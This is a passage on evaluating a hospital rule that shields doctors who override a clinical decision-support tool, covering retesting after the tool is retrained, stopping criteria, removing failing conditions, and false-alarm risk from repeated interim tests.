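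Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes the algorithm stays the same throughout a trial, so the result applies to the version doctors used. The hospitals should test the rule again whenever the developer retrains the tool or changes its inputs or cutoff. They can start by logging the new version's recommendations for current patients without showing them to doctors. If the new version changes fewer than, say, 2% of recommendations and every listed condition still picks out enough errors to pass its threshold, a round of planted cases may be sufficient. Otherwise the hospitals should repeat the trial.

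The hospitals should also decide before the trial what result would end the rule. With 6,350 decisions on each side, a finding of no difference in errors would have a margin of about 1.5 points, which would rule out the two-point drop they hoped for. In that case, if the second panel still blamed doctors who had the criteria less than the first panel did, the rule would have moved blame without preventing harm, and the hospitals should withdraw or rewrite it. They could keep the promise of protection if they think doctors used to take too much of the blame, but they should not present it as a safety measure.

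A single condition can fail while the rest of the rule works. If a condition leads doctors to keep patients in the hospital against the tool's advice, and audits find that fewer than one in six of those patients needed to stay, the condition no longer meets the hospital's threshold and should be removed. If the rule itself causes serious harm, such as a dangerous delay, that is a reason to suspend the whole rule immediately.

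The hospitals should set the dates of the other checks in advance. If they tested the accumulated results every month at the usual 5% level, they would have roughly a one in five chance of a false alarm within a year.
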